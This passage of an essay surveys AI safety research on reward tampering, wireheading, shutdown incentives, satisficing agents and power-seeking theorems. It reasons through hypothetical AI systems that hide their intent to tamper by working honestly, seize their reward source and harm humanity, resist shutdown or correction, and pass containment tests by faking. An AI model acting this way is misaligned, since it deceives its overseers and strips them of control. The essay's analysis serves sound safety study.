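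Some invented numbers illustrate the value of waiting. Suppose honest work brings a reward of 0.5 per step. If the system tampers now, it gets 1 per step, but after each step there is a 20% chance that people notice and end its reward for good. It could instead work honestly for 50 steps while secretly preparing, and then tamper with that chance reduced to 0.1% per step.

With a discount factor of 0.99, tampering today is worth about 5, honest work forever is worth 50, and waiting to tamper is worth about 75. A system this far-sighted therefore waits, and for 50 steps it appears to be working honestly. With a discount factor of 0.5, tampering today is worth 1.67 and either of the other plans about 1, so the system tampers at once and people catch it.

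Hackable rewards would act as a safety valve only if a system tampered as soon as it could, and a system that plans far enough ahead has reason to wait. This also makes the claim hard to test, since a system that is waiting behaves just like one that has no interest in tampering.

The weakest step in the paper's argument is the one where the system reinterprets its past. Bengio and co-authors call this the uniquely correct way for it to generalise from its training. That is true if generalising correctly means getting as much reward as possible. But a trained system may not do that in new situations, as when the video-game agent ran past the coin. Bengio and co-authors say that an AI would need a deep understanding of computing and machine learning to draw the right conclusion about tampering, though they also point out that AI companies are working hard to make their systems good at AI research.

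*Reward button alignment* (2025), a post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, removes some of this uncertainty by describing a system whose programmers deliberately make it want reward. They connect the reward function to a button on a wall, let the system learn about the world, turn off its other motivations, and then press the button a few times while it watches on video. Byrnes compares this to giving a person an addictive drug. A few presses should be enough, just as one delicious meal at a restaurant is enough to make a person work out how to get back there.

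The operators can then offer the system deals. In one of Byrnes's examples, they give it $100,000 and promise to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. They will wait a year before pressing it, to check for crimes and other misconduct. Byrnes thinks such a system would do a lot of useful work, as long as it couldn't manipulate its operators or take the button.

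Once it could do either, it would no longer need the deals. It would want to seize the button and, if possible, wipe out humanity so that nobody could interfere. Byrnes is confident that its aims would conflict with human power in the long run, but much less sure what it would do after winning. It might force people to press the button over and over, build a robot to press it, or breed a tamer kind of human that enjoys pressing buttons. He is unsure because the system would be applying what it had learned to an unfamiliar situation, and some of its choices would be irreversible.

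A reader questioned whether a very intelligent system would go on wanting the button, since human addicts often want to stop wanting their drug or to find a better one. Byrnes answered that addicts want to quit because the drug competes with many other things they care about, whereas the programmers in this set-up have turned off the system's other motivations. That answers the objection for Byrnes's system, but a system without competing motivations is unusual. One with several motivations might well decide that the button was an intrusion and get rid of it.

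### What the argument needs

These arguments all concern a system that plans over the long term, wants reward itself, and knows that something could take the reward away. A developer could try to build a system that lacks one of these traits, so that the arguments don't apply to it.

In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Byrnes quotes, Bostrom proposed a way to discourage an AI from planning long-term. The AI would value secret number sequences, called tokens. Its makers would generate them in advance and store them where they could quickly destroy them. The AI couldn't produce the tokens by wireheading, because only the right sequences would count. The first token would give it 99% of the utility it could ever get, the second 99% of what was left, and so on, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.01. If rebelling carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating carried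 less than 1%, the AI would cooperate.

The weakness, as Bostrom recognised, is that the AI might not trust the people holding the tokens, who could change their minds, demand more work or fall ill. If the AI thinks the next token would be safer in its own possession, its extreme short-sightedness gives it no reason not to take it. Byrnes adds that developers no longer know how to give an AI such a utility function, and considers the tokens only marginally better than a button on a wall.

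Others would design agents that don't seek reward. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a reply to Ring and Orseau, recommends that an agent calculate utility from its model of the world, so that it gains nothing by faking its observations. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. Hibbard's agent would have no reason to protect a hacked reward, though it might still have reason to protect itself, as Omohundro's chess program does.

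One participant in the 2019 exchange suggested that a wireheading system could respond to the threat by editing its own expectations to predict a 100% chance of survival, instead of taking over the universe. Dai replied that it's easy to build a system that wouldn't do this, because it would judge the edit by its current expectations. If it currently puts the risk of losing its reward at 1% per step, it can predict that believing the risk to be zero would leave the real risk at 1% and its expected total reward at about 50.

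A system that had never learned about its off switch, or had no way to affect it, would keep its maximum reward and leave people alone, as in Bach's joke. But a system capable of disabling its overseers would almost certainly know that it had overseers.

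## Which kinds of tampering leave a system able to plan

*The Lebowski Theorem* lists several things an AI might find easier than conquering the world. It could bribe a person to change its source code, copy itself with an easier reward function, or fire gamma rays into its own memory until its utility counter shows the maximum. People call all of these wireheading, but they have different effects on the ability to plan. A successful bribe leaves a working planner with altered code. Copying leaves the original unchanged and adds a second system with an easier reward function. The gamma rays might well ruin the memory the system uses to plan.

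A wireheaded system has reason to protect its reward only if, after the tampering, it can still compare plans and some of those plans would still leave it worse off than others.

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) identifies six kinds of tampering. It considers partially embedded agents, whose actions can affect some of their own inner parts as well as the outside world. Such an agent's sensors turn the world into an observation, an updating routine turns observations into beliefs, and a reward function turns observations or beliefs into a reward. The agent can alter the observation, the belief or the reward number, or any of the three processes that produce them. Not all of these increase the reward in every design. For example, if the reward doesn't depend on what the agent observes, faking observations won't increase it.

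Majha and colleagues tried four of the six by adding new versions of the wireheading tile to the AIXIjs grid. Depending on the version, the tile replaced the reward number, the reward function, the observations or the process that produces observations. The agents had limited computing power and sometimes missed the chance to tamper, but they took it consistently once they planned far enough ahead. The grids contained only walls, reward dispensers and the wireheading tile, so nothing threatened an agent's reward after it had tampered. The experiments therefore don't show what an agent would do to protect that reward.

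### False input to the reward sensor

Everitt and colleagues separate tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. In one of their examples of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to fake its arrival, and stops driving. The reward function still works but receives false data. The planner also still works, so if the car values future reward, it has a reason to keep mechanics away from the receiver.

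Everitt and Hutter (2016) formalise input tampering in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. A judge observes the state of the world, s, and awards u(s), but the agent receives r = d(u(s)), where d is any distortion the agent has introduced. A reward-maximising agent scores an action by Σ B(s | action) B(r | s) r, where B gives the agent's predicted probabilities, while a utility-maximising agent scores it by Σ B(s | action) u(s).

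Suppose a chess agent receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and wins 70% of its games. Playing honestly is worth 0.4 to both a reward-maximiser and a utility-maximiser. Rigging the sensor to report 1 while losing the game is worth 1 to the reward-maximiser and −1 to the utility-maximiser. The rigging changes r but doesn't affect the ability the agent needs for planning, which is predicting what its actions will do to the world, B(s | action).

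Everitt and Hutter compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an experience machine, which gives its user the most pleasant delusions possible but makes them useless to the real world. A reward-maximiser would enter the machine, but a utility-maximiser would not. Anyone who entered for the pleasure would presumably want the machine to keep running.

Faking a sensor's input can damage planning if the planner relies on that sensor. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent has some reason to leave the sensor alone, because it needs accurate observations to find its way. In one of their gridworlds, the agent sees only four tiles and can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its own lens. Its best strategy is to cover all four tiles and then walk to the goal area, so it walks the last part without seeing where it is going. An agent that can't see its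 surroundings might not notice an engineer approaching. If the reward function uses a separate camera, the agent can fake that camera's input and still see normally.

### A rewritten reward function

Rewriting the reward function doesn't impair the agent's view of its environment. Everitt and colleagues mention that some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular series of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. The score would then no longer depend on how the agent played, but the agent would still see the game as clearly as before.

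A blue-counting robot that rewrote its counter to return the same large number every time would have no more reason to look for blue things. But it would receive that number only while the program ran, so it would still have a reason to stop people from unplugging the computer or restoring the old counter. One participant in the 2019 exchange about hackable rewards argued instead that such a robot would have no more reason to worry about anything else. Of all the kinds of tampering, rewriting the counter best fits the argument about protecting a maximum reward, because the agent can still see and plan, and it has a large reward to lose.

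### A rewritten utility function

The standard a utility-maximising agent uses to judge outcomes is part of the agent, so rewriting it would change the agent's own goal. Omohundro's chess machine would not rewrite its standard or edit its tally of wins, because neither change would win it any games.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, allows three exceptions. An agent might have a strange goal about its own utility function, such as maximising the time during which the stored function equals zero. An agent whose utility function took up a lot of memory might delete parts it never expected to use. And an agent in a conflict might deter its opponent by adding a desire for revenge to its utility function and showing the opponent the change. Only the strange goal might make the agent more docile, and Omohundro doubts anyone would want to build an agent with such a goal.

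If Omohundro is right, wireheading doesn't limit a utility-maximising agent. A chess machine that leaves its tally alone also resists shutdown, copies itself onto other machines and steals resources, since all of these help it win games. Tomasik (2014) suggests that an agent may avoid wireheading either because it is too stupid to find out how or because it is smart enough to see that wireheading would defeat its current goals. If so, wireheading would affect only systems of intermediate intelligence and any whose goal is the reward signal itself.

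Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, is less sure that advanced systems would refuse, and considers the problem unsolved for rational self-improving machines above a certain level of ability. The paper's historical example is Eurisko, a program from the late 1970s that could change its own rules and goals to make discoveries. Its creator, Doug Lenat, would leave it running overnight and often found it "dead" in the morning. The program had assigned the same value to making no errors as to making productive discoveries, and then avoided errors by doing nothing for the rest of the night. To remedy this, Lenat put the code for its reward function where Eurisko couldn't modify it.

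Eurisko is a real case of a self-limiting defect, but it doesn't refute Omohundro's argument, which is about systems that use their current goals to judge a proposed change. Eurisko instead changed its standards and then did well by the new ones.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, make this difference precise. They define three agents, each of which can rewrite itself at any step:

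- The hedonistic agent scores each future step by whatever utility function it will have at that step.
- The ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if nothing it did to itself could affect them.
- The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and it knows that a changed version of itself would act differently.

Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the discounted total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). The hedonistic agent reaches that maximum by giving itself a utility function that always returns 1. The ignorant agent assigns the same score to rewriting itself and leaving itself alone, so it may do either. It could damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer. The realistic agent makes only changes that leave its behaviour optimal for its original goal.

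Hibbard showed in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent of the realistic kind won't rewrite its utility function if it modifies itself only when this brings a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues remove that assumption in their 2016 paper and show that even if the agent chooses arbitrarily between equally good options, its changes to itself are essentially harmless to its original goal.

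A realistic agent is not necessarily harmless to people, because if its designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct the goal. The result also covers only changes to the agent itself. Suppose a realistic agent's utility is the latest reward it received. It would refuse to wirehead by replacing that utility function with one that always returns 1, but it might still wirehead by hacking the chess program that sends the reward.

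In a later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues add that an agent can judge the future by its current reward function without defending that function. In their example, the function wrongly rewards rocks, and a user will change it to reward diamonds if the agent passes by. An agent that foresees how the change would affect its later actions walks around the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as though its current function will guide all its later actions neither avoids the user nor tampers with the function, and ends up collecting diamonds. Omohundro's chess machine resists correction because it anticipates what a corrected machine would do, and designers could in principle leave out that foresight.

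That leaves the hedonistic agent, which has given itself a utility of 1 forever. In the worst case, according to the 2016 paper, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its false utility, and may be hard to stop. In a milder case, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. The paper doesn't work out when each case applies, but it depends partly on what the new function counts. With a discount factor of 0.99, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 100. If the 1s stop at shutdown, a shutdown after ten steps reduces the total to about 10, so the agent has a strong reason to prevent it. If the new function also assigns 1 to every step after a shutdown, the total is 100 either way, and the agent has no preference.

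### Shutdown and the sign of the reward

How much an agent loses by being shut down therefore depends on the value it assigns to shutdown. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations or rewards and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent that adds up expected rewards treats death exactly like a state with a reward of 0 forever, even if nobody programs that value in.

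Suppose an agent can earn 0.4 per step and has a discount factor of 0.9, so that it expects a total of 4. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, it earns −0.6 per step and expects −6. Adding or subtracting a constant normally doesn't change what such an agent does, and it still ranks different ways of staying alive in the same order. But death is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers dying to carrying on.

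Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows how its environment works and can take an action that would end its existence at once. They prove that the agent avoids this action if rewards are never negative and some other action is worth more than 0, but takes it if all rewards are negative.

If rewards range from −1 to 0, a wireheading system that holds its reward at 0 forever expects a total of 0. It would get the same total if it were shut down, so it has no reason to resist shutdown. It would still have a reason to resist an engineer who wanted to repair the reward channel, because that would bring back the negative rewards. Multiplying the maximum reward by a million doesn't affect the argument about protecting it, but moving the zero point can reverse the conclusion.

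Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They warn that a suicidal agent is a safety risk, and that it is hard to design a reasonably safe way for it to end its existence. An agent that couldn't reach its own off switch might, for example, try to frighten people into switching it off. The effect disappears if the agent's model of the world treats being switched off as a state with its own reward. If that state gives a reward of −1 forever, the agent will again prefer to keep running.

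### Rewritten expectations

A system with a lot to lose might still be harmless if it were certain that it would never lose it. The participant who raised the example of the blue-counting robot had suggested that a wireheading system could edit its forecast of its own survival. Wei Dai replied that the system would judge that edit using its current, unedited forecast.

A system that receives a reward of 0.5 per step, with a 1% risk of losing it permanently after each step and a discount factor of 0.99, expects a total of about 25. If it rewrites the reward function to pay 1, it expects about 50. If it instead edits its forecast so that survival looks certain, its later self will also calculate a total of 50. But it has to decide whether to make that edit using its current forecast, which still includes the 1% risk and predicts a total of only 25 after the edit. The total may be lower still,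 because a system that believes it is safe stops taking precautions.

The participant wasn't satisfied and asked why a system would modify its reward but not its expectations when both are pieces of code. Dai answered that a reward-maximising agent tries to increase a signal that comes from outside, which it can do by changing whatever computes the signal but not by changing its forecast. The participant accepted this for a robot that holds a blue screen in front of its camera, and agreed that the robot would then try to keep people from taking the screen away. The discussion ended without settling whether a robot would ever modify its own code on purpose rather than by accident.

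Dai's reply seems right for any agent that understands what it is editing. Everitt and colleagues reach a compatible result for agents whose reward depends on their beliefs. Such an agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model if it foresees how changing the model would affect its later actions.

The reply fails for an agent that doesn't know the code is its own. The participant described a robot that treats its own program as another object in the world. It notices that a large number at one place in the program goes with a large reward, so it makes the number larger. That place might hold the reward, the forecast or something the robot needs in order to think, so an agent like this could make itself harmless, but only by luck. The ignorant agent in the 2016 paper lacks the same knowledge. Muehlhauser and Helm had this sort of weakness in mind when they doubted that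 an agent with no model of itself could protect its hardware.

The reply also fails when the reward comes from the belief itself. Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that receives more reward the tidier it believes the room to be. The robot might find this belief in its memory and edit it, which would increase its reward. They consider it unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly would do so. Even if the robot did, it would keep its true beliefs about the off switch, so it could still plan to protect its reward. Only a robot whose reward depended on its confidence in its own survival would have this kind of reason to edit its beliefs about the off switch.

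A system can also become certain of its survival without any tampering. Martin and colleagues examine AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learner with unlimited computing power, in a world that might kill it at any step. Only AIXI's own death could be evidence for the dangerous world over an otherwise identical safe one, and AIXI can't learn from its death. Each step it survives therefore makes the safe world seem more likely. Suppose a simpler learner starts by giving equal probability to a safe world and one with a 10% risk of death per step. After surviving 20 steps, it gives the dangerous world a probability of only about 11%, even if it lives in that world. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of the risk of death on its actual path goes to zero, whatever the true risk.

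Relying on this would be rash, because the estimate only approaches zero in the limit, and until then AIXI still expects some risk. AIXI also can't correct its beliefs about dangers it always avoids. If it believes that jumping off a cliff would kill it, it never jumps, so it never gets any evidence that jumping is safe. An AI that had always avoided provoking its operators might likewise go on believing that provoking them would get it switched off.

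### Damage to the machinery that plans

Some tampering would leave an AI harmless. *Superintelligence and wireheading*, a forum post, divides an AI into a part that proposes plans and a part that evaluates them. A sudden increase in computing power might break the planning part's rules of thumb. For example, its rough model of a human might begin to match rocks and waterfalls, and the AI would expect them to give intelligent answers. An AI in that state would be useless but not a disaster. If the evaluating part broke down instead, the AI could keep all its competence but have nearly random values.

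The gamma rays could do either, depending on where they hit. An agent that understood this and cared about its future reward would look for a safer method, so the agents most likely to seriously damage their planners are those that are short-sighted or don't understand their own construction. Even an agent that does so may leave behind a dangerous successor. In one version of the 2019 story about an AI that wants current to flow through a wire, the AI writes a second AI on an outside computer before it can edit its own code, and gives it the goal of maximising the current in that same wire. The first AI then burns itself out. The second retrieves the burnt-out circuit boards from the rubbish and devotes all the resources it can get to protecting and powering them.

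In the 2026 forum proposal to contain AI by letting it wirehead, the author tries to specify which damage would make a system safe. The author argues that a system can protect itself only if it can represent a later self worth protecting. Without any notion of a next moment, it couldn't carry out a plan of more than one step, however much reward it had. The author suggests testing for this condition by checking whether the system has stopped responding to inputs that arrive one after another, and claims that a dangerous system couldn't fake the result because faking requires the step-by-step processing that a safe system has lost. But this rules out faking only by systems that have lost that processing. A system that can still plan could pass the test by not responding for as long as that suited it.

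The author also can't find a way to produce the condition on existing computers. Corrupting the clock would crash the system. Making future states count for less could weaken its reason to protect itself, but it would still process events in order, so the proposed test wouldn't work. Making each tick of the clock feel like a thousand years would be worse than doing nothing, because the system would then have a thousand years of reward to defend at the next tick. The remaining option is a system stuck in a high-reward loop, which might look inert from the outside, but the author concedes that it would still have every reason to preserve itself because it would have something extremely valuable to protect.

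## Whether a satisficing system stops at good enough

An AI system that settled for an acceptable result, as Simon's house seller does, might leave most of the world alone because it already had enough, even though it could still plan just as well.

Simon was writing about people, and a programmer needs a more exact rule. Writers on AI safety have used "satisficer" for at least three different agents. Suppose each of them makes paperclips and has a target of 9:

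- The expected-utility satisficer accepts any plan whose expected number of paperclips is 9 or more.
- The bounded-utility maximiser picks the plan with the highest E[min(paperclips, 9)], so paperclips beyond the ninth count for nothing.
- The search satisficer looks at plans one at a time and carries out the first acceptable one it finds.

They can respond differently to a gamble that has a 10^-100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips and otherwise produces none, so that the expected number is 10. The expected-utility satisficer accepts the gamble, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. The bounded-utility maximiser values 10^101 paperclips no more than 9, so the gamble is worth only 9 × 10^-100 to it, and it strongly prefers to make nine paperclips. The search satisficer might do either. If it judges plans by the expected number of paperclips, it accepts the gamble whenever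 it finds it before a more sensible plan.

The agents also differ in when they stop working. A 90% chance of having made ten paperclips gives an expected 9 paperclips, which is enough for the expected-utility satisficer. The bounded-utility maximiser's utility is capped at 9, so the same chance gives it an expected utility of only 8.1, and it keeps working.

### The route through self-modification

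Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that an expected-utility satisficer has an easy way to reach its target if it can rewrite its own code. The argument starts from an inequality:

E(U | some agent maximises U) ≥ E(U | some agent satisfices U)

Here U is the utility, such as the number of paperclips, and each side is the amount of it to expect in a world that contains an agent of that kind. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility. A satisficer sometimes takes another, so on average it can't do better. (The exception is a world where other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers.)

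Suppose the satisficer has found a complicated strategy that would reach its threshold. It could carry out the strategy itself, or it could rewrite itself as a maximiser and reach the threshold that way. If the system is good at improving itself, the rewrite may be simpler. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their programming rules out every version of this rewrite.

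A reader called BruceyB gave a case in which the rewrite is the only way to reach the target. An agent with a target of 9 paperclips goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8 paperclips. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and it gets 10 if it turns those down.

Before the toss, the agent works out how many paperclips it can expect if it stays a satisficer. It would accept the 9, because 9 meets its target, so it expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below the target. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. That meets the target, so the agent rewrites itself as a maximiser.

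Another reader disputed this. A bounded-utility maximiser with a cap of 9 counts the 10 paperclips as 9, expects 8.5 whatever it does, and has no reason to rewrite itself. The reader thought an expected-utility satisficer wouldn't rewrite itself either, since an expected 9 is already within its reach. The reader is right about the satisficer if it can commit to a whole strategy before the toss, because it can then plan to refuse the 9 without changing its code. But as Armstrong pointed out, an agent that does this behaves exactly as a maximiser would in the game, even though it hasn't rewritten itself.

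Armstrong eventually agreed with one critic that much of the dispute was about terminology. Expected-utility satisficers tend to become maximisers, and bounded-utility maximisers already are maximisers.

BruceyB admitted that the game show was contrived. The example works because no satisficing plan reaches the target, but in many ordinary situations plenty of plans do. The inequality then shows only that becoming a maximiser would be acceptable. In *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong explains why. If E(U | p) > E(U | q) for two policies p and q, a maximiser choosing between them picks p. A satisficer checks only whether each policy clears the threshold. If q clears it, so does p, and the satisficer may choose either.

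One reader of the 2011 post asked whether a satisficer that already expected to reach its target would be content to stay as it was. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would be enough to meet the target, while staying the same might not be, because a satisficer that was always content with its present state would never get anything done. This is a good answer for a satisficer that hasn't yet found a plan. Once it has found a plan that meets its target, such as pressing a button that makes nine paperclips, both options are acceptable, and Armstrong's argument gives it no reason to prefer becoming a maximiser.

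A search satisficer's choice depends on which option it considers first. If it considers "press the button" before "rewrite myself as a maximiser", it presses the button. A reader who raised this point thought Armstrong's conclusion would still hold if the system considered easy options first and self-modification was easy. Rewriting itself is unlikely to be the system's easiest option for a task as simple as making nine paperclips, but it might be for something like curing a disease.

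### What the threshold leaves open

By 2015 Armstrong had come to think that the main problem with satisficers was that nobody had defined what they would do, rather than that they would try to become maximisers. The threshold doesn't restrict a satisficer to the minimum needed to reach its goal, although people imagine it behaving that way.

Armstrong describes an agent that needs an expected utility of at least 0.5, which it can reach by pressing a button within the next minute to make one paperclip. It could press the button and do nothing else. It could also turn itself into a maximiser of paperclips, or of almost anything else, as long as the button still got pressed. It could press the button after releasing a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese. It could write an enormous Harry Potter story, force people on Reddit to think up creative ways of pressing a button, and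 use the best one. All of these options reach 0.5, so designers who want the agent to press the button and do nothing else have to build in that preference separately.

Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes the same gap in terms of stability. A satisficer would accept building another satisficer, but it would accept building a maximiser just as readily. It can also start maximising without a full rewrite, because at many points in its reasoning it has a ranked list of options, and taking the top one is as easy as taking a random good one. The article therefore argues that a designer who builds a satisficer that seems mild has no guarantee that it will stay mild.

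An obvious fix is to require that the agent's expected utility never fall below the threshold after reaching it, but Armstrong tried to define an agent along these lines and couldn't make it work. Once it reached the threshold, the agent would blind itself or switch itself off, because its estimate could never drop without new information. It would limit itself, but it would be useless for any job that needs ongoing attention.

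Armstrong's 2017 post describes a design that doesn't generally turn into a maximiser: an agent that keeps its expected utility inside a range. Suppose the range is 4 to 6, three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent will have to choose between two of them, picked at random. If it must fix its choices in advance and can't randomise, it has eight possible policies, and only two keep its expected utility in the range. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, and the other reverses all three choices. Both average 5. Both also have circular preferences, which a maximiser never has, so this agent can't stay in its range by becoming a maximiser.

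Aiming for a range of expected utility doesn't rule out extreme plans. An agent that aims for between 0.8 and 1 can adopt a policy with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of 0, and the plan it follows in the successful 90% might be as extreme as any maximiser's. Armstrong told a reader that mixing a maximiser's plan with deliberate inefficiency was not really an improvement.

The agent also has reason to avoid learning things. If it wants its confidence in a claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, it has reason not to watch a video that would show whether the claim is true. A reader suggested that the agent might bring its expected utility to the right level and then destroy itself to keep the estimate there. The reader wondered whether this was an advantage of the design if people wanted self-limiting AI.

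*Anti-Pascaline agent* considers another agent that need not drift towards maximising. The agent calculates expected utility only to a limited precision, and has to set the precision for subagents that it sends out into the world. Higher precision would bring the subagents closer to being plain maximisers. According to a theorem in the post, the agent sets their precision higher than its own in some worlds, lower in others, and exactly the same in others.

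### The last tenth of a percentage point

A bounded-utility maximiser doesn't have this vagueness, because its rule picks out the best plan. It also handles the gamble on 10^101 paperclips sensibly, but it may never have a reason to stop.

Arbital gives the example of an AI tasked with painting one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so extra pink cars are worth nothing in themselves. But the AI can never be completely sure that the job is done, and its expected utility equals its probability of success. If that probability is 99.9%, the AI can still raise it by up to 0.1 percentage points.

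Suppose an inspection would raise an AI's probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. If the inspection has no downside, the AI carries it out. A second inspection might add another 0.009 percentage points and a third 0.0009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so taking another step always beats stopping. Arbital points out that if every plan has a slightly better alternative that takes slightly more energy, the AI will use all the energy it can get. If its goal is to have one pink car, it might paint every object it can reach pink to make it more likely that one of them really is a pink car.

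Bostrom makes the same argument in *Superintelligence* about an AI whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips. The AI can always assign some probability to having hallucinated the paperclips or falsely remembered making them, so it may keep counting and building equipment to count with. Aiming for an exact number doesn't help, since the AI can be as unsure that it made exactly a million as that it made at least a million.

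A small penalty for each step can make the AI stop. If each inspection carries a penalty equivalent to 0.001 points, the AI carries out the inspections worth 0.09 and 0.009 points, skips the one worth 0.0009, and stops at 99.999%. But the penalty has to apply to everything the AI does, including what its helpers do on its behalf.

The calculation also limits how much the AI will risk. People would resist an attempt to take control of the world's resources, and the attempt could fail. If failure means no pink car, an AI that is already 99.9% sure of success will refuse any plan with more than a 0.1% chance of failing. An unbounded maximiser might accept a plan with only a 1% chance of taking over the world because the prize is so large. The capped agent is therefore safer as long as drastic plans are unreliable, but this protection weakens as the system becomes more capable.

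Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* uses similar reasoning to recommend that companies train AIs to value each additional dollar or unit of computing power less than the one before. An AI whose utility was the square root of its money, for instance, would choose a certain $40 (a utility of 6.3) over an even chance of $100 or nothing (an expected utility of 5), although the gamble is worth $50 on average. Risk aversion makes it cheaper to offer an AI a deal that it prefers to a risky bid for more, but it doesn't give the AI a point at which it has enough.

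### Satisficers and the counting of outcomes

Armstrong argues that a satisficer might turn into a maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that it might seek power even while remaining a satisficer. Turner and others had already proved that, in certain environments, the best policy for most reward functions is to stay alive and keep options open. Turner and Tadepalli show that this tendency doesn't depend on choosing the best policy.

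They illustrate it with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and each is a different utility function. A maximiser goes right under four of them and left under the other two.

Turner and Tadepalli define a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among the outcomes whose expected utility reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 qualify. Under the two utility functions that give the ghost 0, this agent always survives. Under the other four, the ghost and one of the fruits both qualify, so the agent survives half the time, and none of the six functions makes it favour the ghost.

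Averaged over the six utility functions, the satisficer survives two times in three, as often as the maximiser. An agent that picked one of the three outcomes at random would also survive two times in three, because two of the outcomes are fruit, which the agent gets only by staying alive. If staying alive opened up 99 outcomes instead of two, the figure would be 99% for all three agents.

The general property behind this is retargetability. Call the outcomes open to Pac-Man if he stays alive the large set, and death the small set. A decision rule is retargetable if, whenever its settings lead it to choose from the small set, some rearrangement of those settings would lead it to choose from the large one. If there are n separate ways to do this, at least n times as many arrangements of the settings favour the large set as favour the small one. The theorem covers every rule that depends only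 on the expected utilities of the options, even a rule that picks the worst. It doesn't cover a rule that sends Pac-Man into the ghost whatever the utilities are.

The satisficer in this theorem is competent enough to bring about whatever outcome it chooses, however many steps that takes. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A search satisficer need not fit their definition, because its choice depends on the order in which it considers options as well as on their utilities. If it always considers small, local plans first, rearranging the utilities may not be enough to redirect it towards ambitious ones.

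Turner and Tadepalli use another video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, to argue that better training methods will be more retargetable. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards will make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will stay for a key if keys are worth more than swords, and will leave to get a sword if the two values are swapped. They therefore speculate that sufficiently advanced training will, for most reward settings, produce systems that seek power in the real world. They also say that their results don't prove that anyone will build such a system, and give no cause for concern if the system is aligned with human interests.

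Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises three objections to the earlier theorem and expects many of them to apply to its successors.

An agent could avoid shutdown without coming close to disempowering humanity. In the theorem, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve whatever goals it might have. An agent that wants to save the whales or drink green tea would seek power in this sense. Arguments that such agents would cause a catastrophe depend on the much stronger claim that they would seek enough power to disempower people permanently.

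Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If a defender accepts this, designers have an easy way to keep agents harmless. The defender could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much the same, but then counting states is not a reliable guide to whether agents avoid shutdown either.

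The remaining objection is that a rearranged utility function belongs to a different agent. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two numbers swapped would rather rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to have become a criminal, and training doesn't pick an AI's values by shuffling numbers either.

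The Dreamland objection exposes a real weakness, because the count depends on how the outcomes are divided. If someone splits Pac-Man's death into a hundred deaths that differ only in the colour of the ghost, most arrangements of the utilities favour dying. The objection about rearranged values is less decisive, because its strength depends on whether training reliably gives systems roughly the values that developers intend. Thorstad's evidence that it does includes an exchange in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. That refusal shows that the model can give the right answer in conversation, but it is much weaker evidence of how a far more capable system would act.

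Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic but also finds the existing theorems limited. They rest on specific assumptions about what agents want, typically a discounted sum of rewards, and about the situations agents face. Turner and Tadepalli rely less on the assumption about rewards, since their result allows any utility function over a finite list of outcomes. Assuming that agents maximise expected utility, Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But people often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants, so the idea may predict little. It predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

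Even if these criticisms are right, picking at random among good-enough outcomes does not by itself make a satisficer less likely than a maximiser to keep its options open.

### Aiming at the target instead of past it

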